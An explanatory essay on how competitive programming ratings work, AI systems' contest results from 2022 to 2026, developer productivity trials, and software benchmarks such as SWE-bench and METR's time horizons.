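# Competitive Programming Ratings, Developer Productivity and the Automation of AI Research

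## What contest ratings and developer productivity each measure

In competitive programming, entrants write short programs to solve fully specified problems under a time limit, and a machine scores them. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, one of the sport's top events, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Estimating how soon AI could automate AI research requires deciding which of these two activities that research is more like, and knowing what each result measures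 helps with that comparison.

### From problem statement to verdict

A contest problem is fully specified in its statement, which gives the input format, the required output, the maximum input size, and the time and memory limits. Suppose a problem asks for the closest two among 200,000 points on a map and allows the program two seconds to run. Comparing every pair would take about 20 billion comparisons, which is far too slow, so the entrant has to find a method that needs only a few million steps. Finding that method is most of the difficulty, and the program itself may be fifty lines long.

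The entrant then submits the code to an online judge, a server that compiles it and runs it on hidden test inputs. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of the contest site Codeforces, set out the site's default rules more than a decade ago. A program passes a test under these rules if it exits normally, stays within both limits and prints the correct answer. Otherwise the entrant gets a verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". The judge runs only a small set of tests during the round and the full set afterwards, so a solution that passes at first can still fail. A 1,000-point problem loses 4 points a minute and another 50 for each earlier attempt, so an entrant who solves it at minute 50 on the third try earns 700.

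Contest organisers treat ambiguity in a problem as a fault. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly contest for school pupils, contestants may ask yes/no questions about a task. Under the 2026 IOI rules, the committee generally answers "yes" or "no" only if the task statement is wrong, ambiguous or confusing. The 2026 rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams, require the judges to solve every World Finals problem beforehand in at least two groups of programming languages, so finalists know that someone has already solved each problem they are given.

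The main contests differ in how long they last, what they give credit for and what they charge for a failed attempt.

| Contest | Entrants | Time and problems | Credit | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces round | individuals, online | usually 2 hours, 5 problems | full solutions only | 50 points |
| IOI | school pupils, individually | two days, 3 tasks in 5 hours each day | partial, by subtask | none |
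| ICPC World Finals | university teams of three sharing one computer | 5 hours, usually ten or more problems | full solutions only | 20 minutes, if the team later solves the problem |
| AtCoder final 2026, algorithm division | individual finalists | 7 hours, 5 problems | full solutions only | 5 minutes |
| AtCoder final 2026, heuristic division | individual finalists | two days, 1 problem | by quality of the answer | none, but a 5-minute wait between submissions |

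The IOI's rules suit an AI system that can generate many candidate programs, because a contestant may submit up to 50 times per task and keeps the best score on each subtask. The ICPC penalizes this approach by adding 20 minutes to a team's total time for each rejected attempt at a problem it eventually solves.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs separate algorithm and heuristic contests. Each problem in the algorithm division has an exact answer, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists problems worth 900 to 2,500 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, who won the heuristic division in 2025, described the on-site algorithm problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, which is close to the reverse of much professional programming.

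In the heuristic division, finding the best possible answer is impractical, so entrants compete to find better answers than their rivals. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the final ranking uses new inputs, so tuning a program to the inputs used for provisional scores does not help. Heuristic contests are the format closest to industrial work. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, which introduces a benchmark made from past heuristic contests, compares the problems to logistics and factory planning and puts the effort at several hours to several weeks. However, the organisers still fix the scoring rule in advance, and a machine applies it.

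### What a rating predicts

An Elo-style rating is a number inferred from results against other entrants, and differences between ratings predict who will do better. The method comes from chess. If entrant A has rating R_a and entrant B has rating R_b, then A's expected score against B (the chance that A finishes ahead, leaving ties aside) is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

The formula gives an entrant rated 2,400 about a 91% chance of finishing ahead of one rated 2,000. The exponent is −400/400, or −1, and 1/(1 + 10⁻¹) is about 0.91. A 200-point lead gives about a 76% chance. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of finishing ahead by ten.

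The 400 is a choice of units. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) work out that without it a player with a 75% chance of winning would lead by 0.477 of a point; multiplying by 400 turns that into a lead of 191. Nor does the zero of the scale mean anything. Add 1,000 points to everybody and every prediction stays the same, so a rating of 3,000 is informative only to someone who knows the crowd it came from. (On Codeforces, 3,000 is where the top tier, "legendary grandmaster", begins.)

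*Open Codeforces Rating System* (Mirzayanov, 2015) explains how Codeforces extends the two-player formula to rounds with many entrants. An entrant's expected place is one plus the sum of every other entrant's chance of finishing ahead of them. Before one round in 2015, the top-rated entrant, at 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and another, at 3029, had about 10.7. After the round, the site takes the geometric mean of the entrant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have predicted that place, and moves the entrant's rating halfway towards it. For someone expected to come 16th who comes 4th, the geometric mean is 8, so their rating moves halfway towards that of an entrant expected to come 8th. A further small correction keeps ratings from inflating.

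Unlike other contest ratings, the rating for AtCoder's heuristic contests can never fall, because AtCoder designed it to value an entrant's best performances over the average. It is not comparable with the other ratings.

### How a model gets a rating

An AI model can get a rating without entering a contest. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, gave models 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests held between May and November 2024, and had a bot submit the answers to the site's own judge. For each contest they worked out where the model's score would have placed it among the humans who had taken part, and then solved for the rating that predicts that place. With n humans rated r_1 to r_n and a model that would have come m-th, the estimate is the r for which

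m = the sum over all i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

In a hypothetical contest, if 100 humans all had ratings of 1,500 and the model would have come 10th, each term must equal 0.1. Then 10^((r − 1,500)/400) must equal 9, so r is about 1,882.

This is a sensible procedure, but it differs from sitting the contest in ways that can raise or lower a model's score. Quan and colleagues assumed that a model answers within the first minute and gave it no time penalty, which helps the model. They also stopped it after eight attempts per problem, which they thought might hold its score slightly below its real ability. Other evaluations are looser. *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI is changing competitive programming, objects to tests that count a problem as solved if any one of many samples passes, since contestants are penalized for wrong guesses. It also points out that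 humans watch the live rankings and change the order in which they attempt problems, which simulations usually leave out.

A developer might say that leakage is less worrying than it would have been in 2023, but it remains a problem for old contest questions.

*(Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The text continues here.)*

Old problems pose another difficulty because their solutions are public and may have been in a model's training data. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems released after 2022. Entering a system in a live contest removes that doubt and gives it the same time limit as the human contestants, but not the same hardware. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that outscored every contestant at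 IOI 2026, working during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system at the AtCoder final also had no internet access, but did have software for applying extra computing power during the contest.

### A developer's working day

A professional developer usually starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that may be one vague line. One issue in the trial by Becker and colleagues concerned a sentence-splitting tool that returned an extra sentence for every extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer has to find the responsible code, decide what the right behaviour would be and check that nothing else relies on the old behaviour. The developer then writes tests and documentation and opens a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before it joins the project. The projects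 in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Their maintainers will have to support the change for years, whereas a contestant can discard a program when the round ends.

Becker and colleagues also reported preliminary evidence on AI agents working alone on such issues. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, often got the core function right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A contest judge checks the program's output and its use of time and memory, so none of these faults would have lowered a contestant's score.

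Writing code also takes up less of a developer's week than outsiders might expect, though estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, coding took about 11% of the week, meetings 12% and debugging 9%. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) put writing code at 29%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which compares several such surveys, cites one figure above 60%, with a definition of coding that includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). If AI made writing code instantaneous and changed nothing else, it would save about 11% of the week by the Microsoft figures and 29% by the smaller study's.

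### Time, output and value

"Productivity" has three meanings in this literature, and a tool can raise one while lowering another.

Time per task is the easiest measure to define. Becker and colleagues divided the expected completion time with AI allowed by the expected time with AI disallowed, then subtracted one. A result of −50% means tasks take half as long, so developers work twice as fast; −20% means they work 1.25 times as fast. Developers defined the tasks before each was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI, so the tools could not change what counted as a task.

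Output is the amount produced in a given period, such as lines of code, pull requests or finished tickets. These counts appeal to companies largely because they already have them. But AI can inflate the counts by writing wordier code for the same function, and developers can inflate them by splitting one change into three. In the trial, tasks with AI allowed produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work even though they took longer, so a study that measured productivity by counting lines would have found a gain.

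Value is how much the work is worth to whoever wanted it. A developer who uses AI to build five dashboards that nobody opens has raised output but added little value, while finding a fault that was corrupting customers' data may be very valuable even if the developer writes only three lines of code. Value is the sense of productivity that matters most to an employer or a research lab, but it has no natural unit. A trial with tasks fixed in advance cannot fully measure it, because AI may also help by making different tasks worth attempting.

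### Doing a task alone and helping a person

Contest results give evidence of whether an AI system can do a task alone, while a productivity trial measures how much the system changes a person's working speed. A system can therefore rank first in contests and still slow a developer down.

Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends 15 minutes explaining the task and 20 checking the result, then does the whole task by hand if the result is unusable. If the AI succeeds half the time, the average is 35 + 30 = 65 minutes, so the developer is slower even though the AI does half the tasks. At a success rate of 90%, the average drops to 41 minutes. The break-even success rate is 35/60, or about 58%, and it rises with the time spent explaining and checking. In a contest, the people entering the AI spend almost no time on either, because the problem statement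 is already written and the judge checks the solution.

Conversely, a tool that never finishes a task alone may still save a developer an hour by finding the right file.

The two questions are related, however. If an AI system could reliably complete the same issues to the maintainers' standard, the developer could hand them over and work on something else, which would produce a large speed-up. Winning contests does not establish this reliability, because contest problems come with a specification and a way to check solutions.

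## Contest results from 2022 to 2026

AI systems went from just below the median entrant in 2022 to ahead of every human finalist in 2026. The table's last column lists the conditions for each result, which matter as much as the scores because most of the Codeforces ratings come from simulations of past rounds and only some of the systems competed live.

| Date | System | Contest | Score | Human comparison | Conditions |
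|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AlphaCode | Codeforces | about 1300 | top 54% | simulated; 10 submissions per problem |
| 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Codeforces | – | 85th percentile | simulated |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Codeforces | 808 | 11th percentile | simulated |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | Codeforces | 1807; 2214 with full selection strategy | 93rd; 98th percentile | simulated |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 213 of 600 | 49th percentile | live; 50 submissions per problem |
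| Early 2025 | o3 | Codeforces | 2724 | 99.8th percentile | simulated |
| Early 2025 | o3 | IOI 2024 problems | 395.64 of 600 | above the gold threshold of about 360 | after the event; 50 submissions |
| July 2025 | OpenAI model | AtCoder heuristic final | 1.65 trillion points | second; winner had 1.81 trillion | live; 10 hours |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI models | IOI 2025 | gold level | behind 5 of 330 | online track; 50 submissions |
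| Sept. 2025 | OpenAI models | ICPC World Finals | 12 of 12 problems | would have come first | no internet |
| Sept. 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | ICPC World Finals | 10 of 12 problems | would have come second | live, remote |
| Dec. 2025 | ALE-Agent | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | first place | 804 human entrants | live; $1,300 of computing |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Codeforces | 3455 | eighth place | past problems |
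| March 2026 | GrandCode | three Codeforces rounds | first in each | all human entrants | live, without the site's approval |
| July 2026 | OpenAI system | AtCoder heuristic final | first place | all human finalists | official exhibition match |
| July 2026 | OpenAI system | AtCoder algorithm final | 8,300 of 8,300 | runner-up had 4,300 | official exhibition match |
| Aug. 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | IOI 2026 | 535.4 of 600 | top human had 498.27 | live but unofficial; up to 760 GPUs |

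### Mass sampling in AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode made up for weak individual programs by writing many of them. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), who worked on OpenAI's contest systems, report in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that AlphaCode and its successor wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten. To choose the ten, AlphaCode first ran its programs on the example inputs in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. It then ran the rest on additional made-up inputs, grouped programs that printed the same outputs, and submitted programs from the largest groups.

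Suppose one program in 100,000 is correct. A million programs would include about ten correct ones, but ten submissions drawn at random would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any. If running the examples eliminates 99.9% of the wrong programs, about 1,000 wrong ones remain, and ten random picks include a correct one nearly 10% of the time. Grouping improves the odds further because correct programs must agree on every input that has a single right answer, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways. A group of ten programs that always agree therefore stands out.

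*GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaCode reached a rating of about 1300, placing it in the top 54% of competitors. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The next gains came from improving individual answers. A computer can score a contest program automatically, so AI developers can use the score to train models. This method, called reinforcement learning on checkable answers, rewards a model when an automatic test confirms its output.

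Aleksander Ficek, Boris Ginsburg and their colleagues at Nvidia published the settings they used for a small contest model, which make the method easy to follow. At each training step the model writes 16 programs for each of 64 problems. A machine compiles and runs all 1,024 programs and gives each a reward of 1 for full credit or 0 for anything less. In the standard version of the method, the training software then compares each program with the others written for the same problem:

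A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the program's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes the text the model wrote to produce a program more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If 4 of the 16 programs pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each passing program and about −0.58 for each failing one. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns most from problems it already solves some of the time.

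A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it writes a program. Training reinforces whatever reasoning ends in a working program, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

El-Kishky and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first large model trained this way, on simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, all held after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o, which was not trained this way, was rated 808. An early version of o1 was rated 1258, and further training raised o1's rating to 1673, the 89th percentile.

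(Percentiles from different papers do not mix well. OpenAI put a rating of 1258 at the 62nd percentile, while AlphaCode's rating of about 1300 was only good enough for the top 54%. The two comparisons must have used different crowds.)

Imitating a stronger model sometimes helped more than reinforcement learning. Ginsburg and colleagues trained their small model on 1.2 million worked answers from a stronger model, which raised its score for a single attempt at the IOI 2025 problems from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 points, and without the imitation stage it raised the score to at most 24.9%. However, imitation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot explain how the strongest models got ahead.

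### What the submission strategy added

For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI combined the two approaches. It trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming problems, called the result o1-ioi, and added a selection strategy much like AlphaCode's. El-Kishky and colleagues describe the strategy in enough detail to separate its contribution from the model's.

The IOI gives partial credit by subtask, so the system treated each subtask separately and sampled 10,000 programs for it. The model wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the subtask's limits. The system collected 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted, and grouped candidate programs whose outputs agreed on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for failing the public examples. It then submitted up to 50 programs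 per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

On Codeforces, the extra training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807. Submitting only programs that passed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection strategy raised it to 2214. Selection added 407 points, three times as much as the extra training. Under the Elo formula, the model with selection has about a 91% chance of finishing ahead of the same trained model without it.

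At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions chosen at random from the same programs would have averaged 156, so the selection strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold threshold. o1-ioi had therefore generated programs good enough for gold, but its strategy failed to select them.

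### Long reasoning and self-written tests

OpenAI's o3 dealt with much of this problem within each attempt. El-Kishky and colleagues gave it more reinforcement learning and the ability to run code, but no hand-built strategy for grouping or ranking programs. They report that o3 often wrote a slow program that tried every possibility, ran it alongside its fast program on small inputs, and compared the outputs. Human contestants also check their programs this way. In one example, o3 tested every string length from one to four this way before accepting its answer.

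An early version of o3 reached a simulated Codeforces rating of 2724. A later version, which OpenAI ran on the IOI 2024 problems after the event, scored 395.64. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. AlphaCode had needed up to a million programs to get a below-median result. The reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in programs, because o3 reasoned at length before writing each one.

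### The finals of 2025

In 2025, AI systems competed against strong human fields in three major contests. In July, an OpenAI model led the AtCoder heuristic final for most of its ten hours before Przemysław Dębiak overtook it. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) reports that he won by about 9.5%. The model finished ahead of the other human finalists, according to Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). Understanding AI later noted, however, that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

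At that summer's IOI, OpenAI entered the online track and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI used an ensemble of general-purpose models. The strongest had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unmodified. A year earlier, a model with extra training for the contest had finished near the median.

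In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The eight failed attempts would have added 160 minutes of penalty time, but OpenAI would still have won because teams are ranked by problems solved, and time only breaks ties. El-Kishky confirmed that the models could run code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems in a combined 677 minutes, which would have placed it second. Gemini competed remotely and started ten minutes after the human teams.

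Smaller companies were also gaining ground in heuristic contests. An agent from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, came 21st among 1,000 human entrants in May 2025. The company's ALE-Agent later won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 humans. Sakana AI put the computing cost at $1,300. The contest was an ordinary online round, so it had a larger but less select field than the world final.

### GrandCode and the Codeforces rounds of March 2026

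In early 2026, Google reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, well inside the site's top tier. Li and colleagues put the model in eighth place, but object that Google tested it on past problems.

Their own system, GrandCode, entered live rounds on March 21, 28 and 29 and finished first in all three. It combines several models built on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight Chinese model. One proposes a mathematical shortcut, which the system checks against a slow, exhaustive program on small cases. Another writes inputs meant to break candidate solutions. The main solver can also continue reinforcement learning on a hard problem during the contest.

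Li and colleagues took 50 Codeforces problems and checked whether solutions that passed the system's own tests also passed the site's hidden tests. With the basic tests, solutions to 42 problems did. Adding inputs on which candidate solutions disagreed and inputs designed to make them fail raised the number to 48. The system solved the last two after using feedback from failed submissions.

There are reasons to discount the live results somewhat. Two of the rounds were in Division 2, which is meant for lower-rated entrants, so the strongest evidence comes from Round 1088, which was open to both divisions. The team also submitted solutions separately as they became ready and entered the full set from a single account only near the end, so failed attempts on the separate submissions did not count against that account. Li and colleagues argue that the effect is small, since no problem took more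 than four attempts. At the usual 50 points per failure, the missing penalty is at most 150 points a problem. They also acknowledge that Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content and removes accounts suspected of using AI, so the organisers had not agreed to the test.

### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

AtCoder, by contrast, invited OpenAI's system to compete and announced the match in advance. OpenAI sponsored the event, and AtCoder offered 600,000 yen to any finalist who beat the AI and finished first.

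Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's system easily won the heuristic final, which was held first, even though the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help humans. Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days of work to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

The algorithm final followed the next day, with twelve human finalists. The field was about as strong as any in competitive programming. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* lists a top-ranked finalist with a rating of 3797. Problems A and B were worth 900 points each, C was worth 1,500, and D and E were worth 2,500 each. OpenAI's system solved A, B and C quickly. Two hours in, it had made several failed attempts at D and E, while no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and then E, finishing with the maximum score of 8,300 points.

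Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for these systems, even within a single contest. The best human scored 4,300, which matches the combined value of A, B and D, so at least one human evidently solved D, the problem that delayed the AI for three hours. No human finalist solved C or E, although C was routine for the AI.

Progress on D and E was slow, which fits Dębiak's observation, reported by The Decoder, that the AI used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere but no longer does. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had typically solved everything in under an hour in tests on earlier contests, and that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He added that six months earlier the system could not have solved most of the set. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which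 OpenAI was about to release publicly.

### The IOI problems of 2026

Nvidia's Nemotron system, which Ginsburg and colleagues ran during the IOI in August, scored 535.4 out of 600. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen, the best of nearly 400 contestants, scored 498.27. The gold threshold was 361.12.

For each problem, the system used up its 50 submissions in five rounds of ten. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs and submitted ten that differed from one another. The judge returned a score for each subtask, and the next round started from the best programs so far. In the fifth round, the system wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

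Five later runs with a simpler version averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest score was just below Xu's, so the system had a real lead over the best human but could still lose on a given run. The IOI did not supervise the live run or include it in the rankings.

### The doubts of 2025

In mid-2025 it was still reasonable to doubt that contest scores reflected strong reasoning. The best-known evidence came from LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark built with the help of olympiad medallists. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) summarizes the benchmark's findings that leading models solved none of the hard problems that human experts can solve, and that their success came more from precise implementation and tool use than from better reasoning.

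The AtCoder algorithm final provides fairly direct evidence against this objection. Precise implementation gives little advantage on its thinking-heavy problems, and the AI solved two that no finalist could. Scores on the benchmark have also risen. Ginsburg and colleagues measured 83.8% for GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, with one attempt per problem, across easy and hard problems combined.

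LiveOIBench, a benchmark of olympiad problems that tested 34 models, placed GPT-5 at about the 82nd percentile of human contestants. OpenAI's entry at the 2025 IOI did much better, using an ensemble of models and 50 submissions per problem. The difference showed that a contest system in 2025 could be much stronger than a model people could use. This is less of a concern now, because the model behind the AtCoder wins was comparable to one that went on sale the same month.

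The live contests of 2026 used new problems, so contamination is not a concern, but the evidence on submission limits is more mixed. At AtCoder, failed attempts matter only as a tie-breaker, and OpenAI's system won by 4,000 points. Nvidia's system stayed within the IOI's submission limit but still depended heavily on the judge's feedback. On the IOI 2025 problems, its general version averaged 343.9 points after one round of submissions and 502.0 after five. Developers seldom have a judge that will return a reliable score within minutes, up to 50 times.

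Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once, or at most 7,600 processor-hours over the two five-hour sessions. In tests on the previous year's problems, the model wrote about 84,000 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. At that rate, 1,800 attempts at one problem would take roughly 150 million tokens. Ginsburg and colleagues caution that the result is not an equal-resource comparison with humans. The Decoder does not report how much computing OpenAI's system used.

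Simpler setups can now solve some very hard problems too. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), published on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), describes an informal test using a problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a Codeforces round on November 21, 2026. Five days later, with one prompt and no internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in about twelve and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in about fifteen and a half. Both programs matched an exhaustive program on thousands of small cases and agreed with each other on six large inputs, but the testers never submitted them to Codeforces. Claude Opus 5.5, whose tools the testers had switched off, returned no solution. It stopped at a command to write an exhaustive checker for its conjecture, which it could not run.

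## Benchmarks built from real software projects

Software benchmarks are closer to paid work than contests are because their code and bug reports come from real projects, but they still use automatic tests to grade answers, as contests do. On the best-known benchmark, AI systems solved about 2% of the tasks in 2023 and more than 95% by mid-2026. How much this rise matters for working developers depends on what the tests check.

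### How a bug report becomes a test

Researchers at Princeton released that benchmark, SWE-bench, in October 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, and each task is an issue that the project's maintainers have already fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of edits to the code).

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Someone had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked each name against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The maintainers replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

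Two groups of tests grade a patch, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. For the username bug, such a test might submit a name with a trailing line break and check that it is rejected. The other group passes before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The model isn't shown any of these tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

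### From 2% to saturation

In *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Bhati (2026) puts the first result at 1.96%. In 2024, the SWE-agent system reached 12.5% by giving a model commands designed for searching, editing and testing code. Bhati credits the interface for this gain, since the underlying model stayed the same.

Some of the early failures were due to flaws in the benchmark, because certain tests rejected correct fixes and some issues were too vague to act on. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. By June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to a table of company-reported figures in R&D World (2026).

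OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark by then. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the maintainers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the issue describes only one.

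That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated 5% to 10%. OpenAI called the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human, so a legitimate score should level off around 84%. Mythos 5's score of 95.5% leaves only about 22 failures, so it must have passed at least roughly 60 of the 82.

Memorization is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID number of the Django username task, returned the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. A strong model might also guess some of the unstated requirements from a project's conventions. Either way, the last ten or fifteen points are weak evidence of better programming.

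OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

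Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published this finding without identifying the broken tasks, so outsiders cannot recompute the scores with those tasks excluded. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about memorization to their own results and continued to report them.

### Whether contest skill carries over

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports how several of OpenAI's contest models scored on software tasks as well as in contests. The software tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects that use web frameworks such as React and Django. If contest training taught only contest tricks, the models that did better in contests would do no better on these tasks.

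| Change of model | Codeforces rating | HackerRank Astra, solved at first attempt | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +10.0 points | +8.1 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +3.0 points | +8.6 points |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | – | +22.8 points |

Each 100-point increase in Codeforces rating came with a gain of about two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (1.8, 2.1 and 2.2 for the three steps). The ratio is surprisingly regular, though three steps are too few to establish a rule. The gains on HackerRank Astra were less even.

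The two abilities rose together, but the results don't show that practice on contest problems caused the gain on software. Each new model had more reinforcement learning in general, and o3 was trained with much more computing power. The natural test would be o1-ioi, which had extra programming training, but OpenAI leaves it out of its discussion of the software results.

The selection strategy behind much of o1-ioi's contest performance was unlikely to transfer to these benchmarks. HackerRank Astra provides no public tests for filtering candidate solutions, and OpenAI used no such strategy on SWE-bench Verified.

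### Time horizons

A model's percentage score depends on how hard the benchmark's tasks are. METR, the research organisation behind the 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, reports the model's time horizon, which is more meaningful outside the benchmark. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

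P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The Elo formula has the same shape, with a longer task corresponding to a stronger opponent. For a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and k equal to 1, the chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour one.

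The curve averages over considerable differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The best models of 2024 had horizons measured in minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added a figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, used METR's enlarged 2026 set of tasks to calculate growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It also predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

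METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Finding the 50% point requires tasks that a model fails about half the time, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even the enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The position of the curve therefore depends on a few very long tasks.

A twelve-hour task on this scale may take a maintainer who knows the project far less time. The people METR timed had never seen the code before, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole.

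### When maintainers review the patches

That last finding came from a small 2025 comparison in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The tasks were large, and the human versions changed over 500 lines on average.

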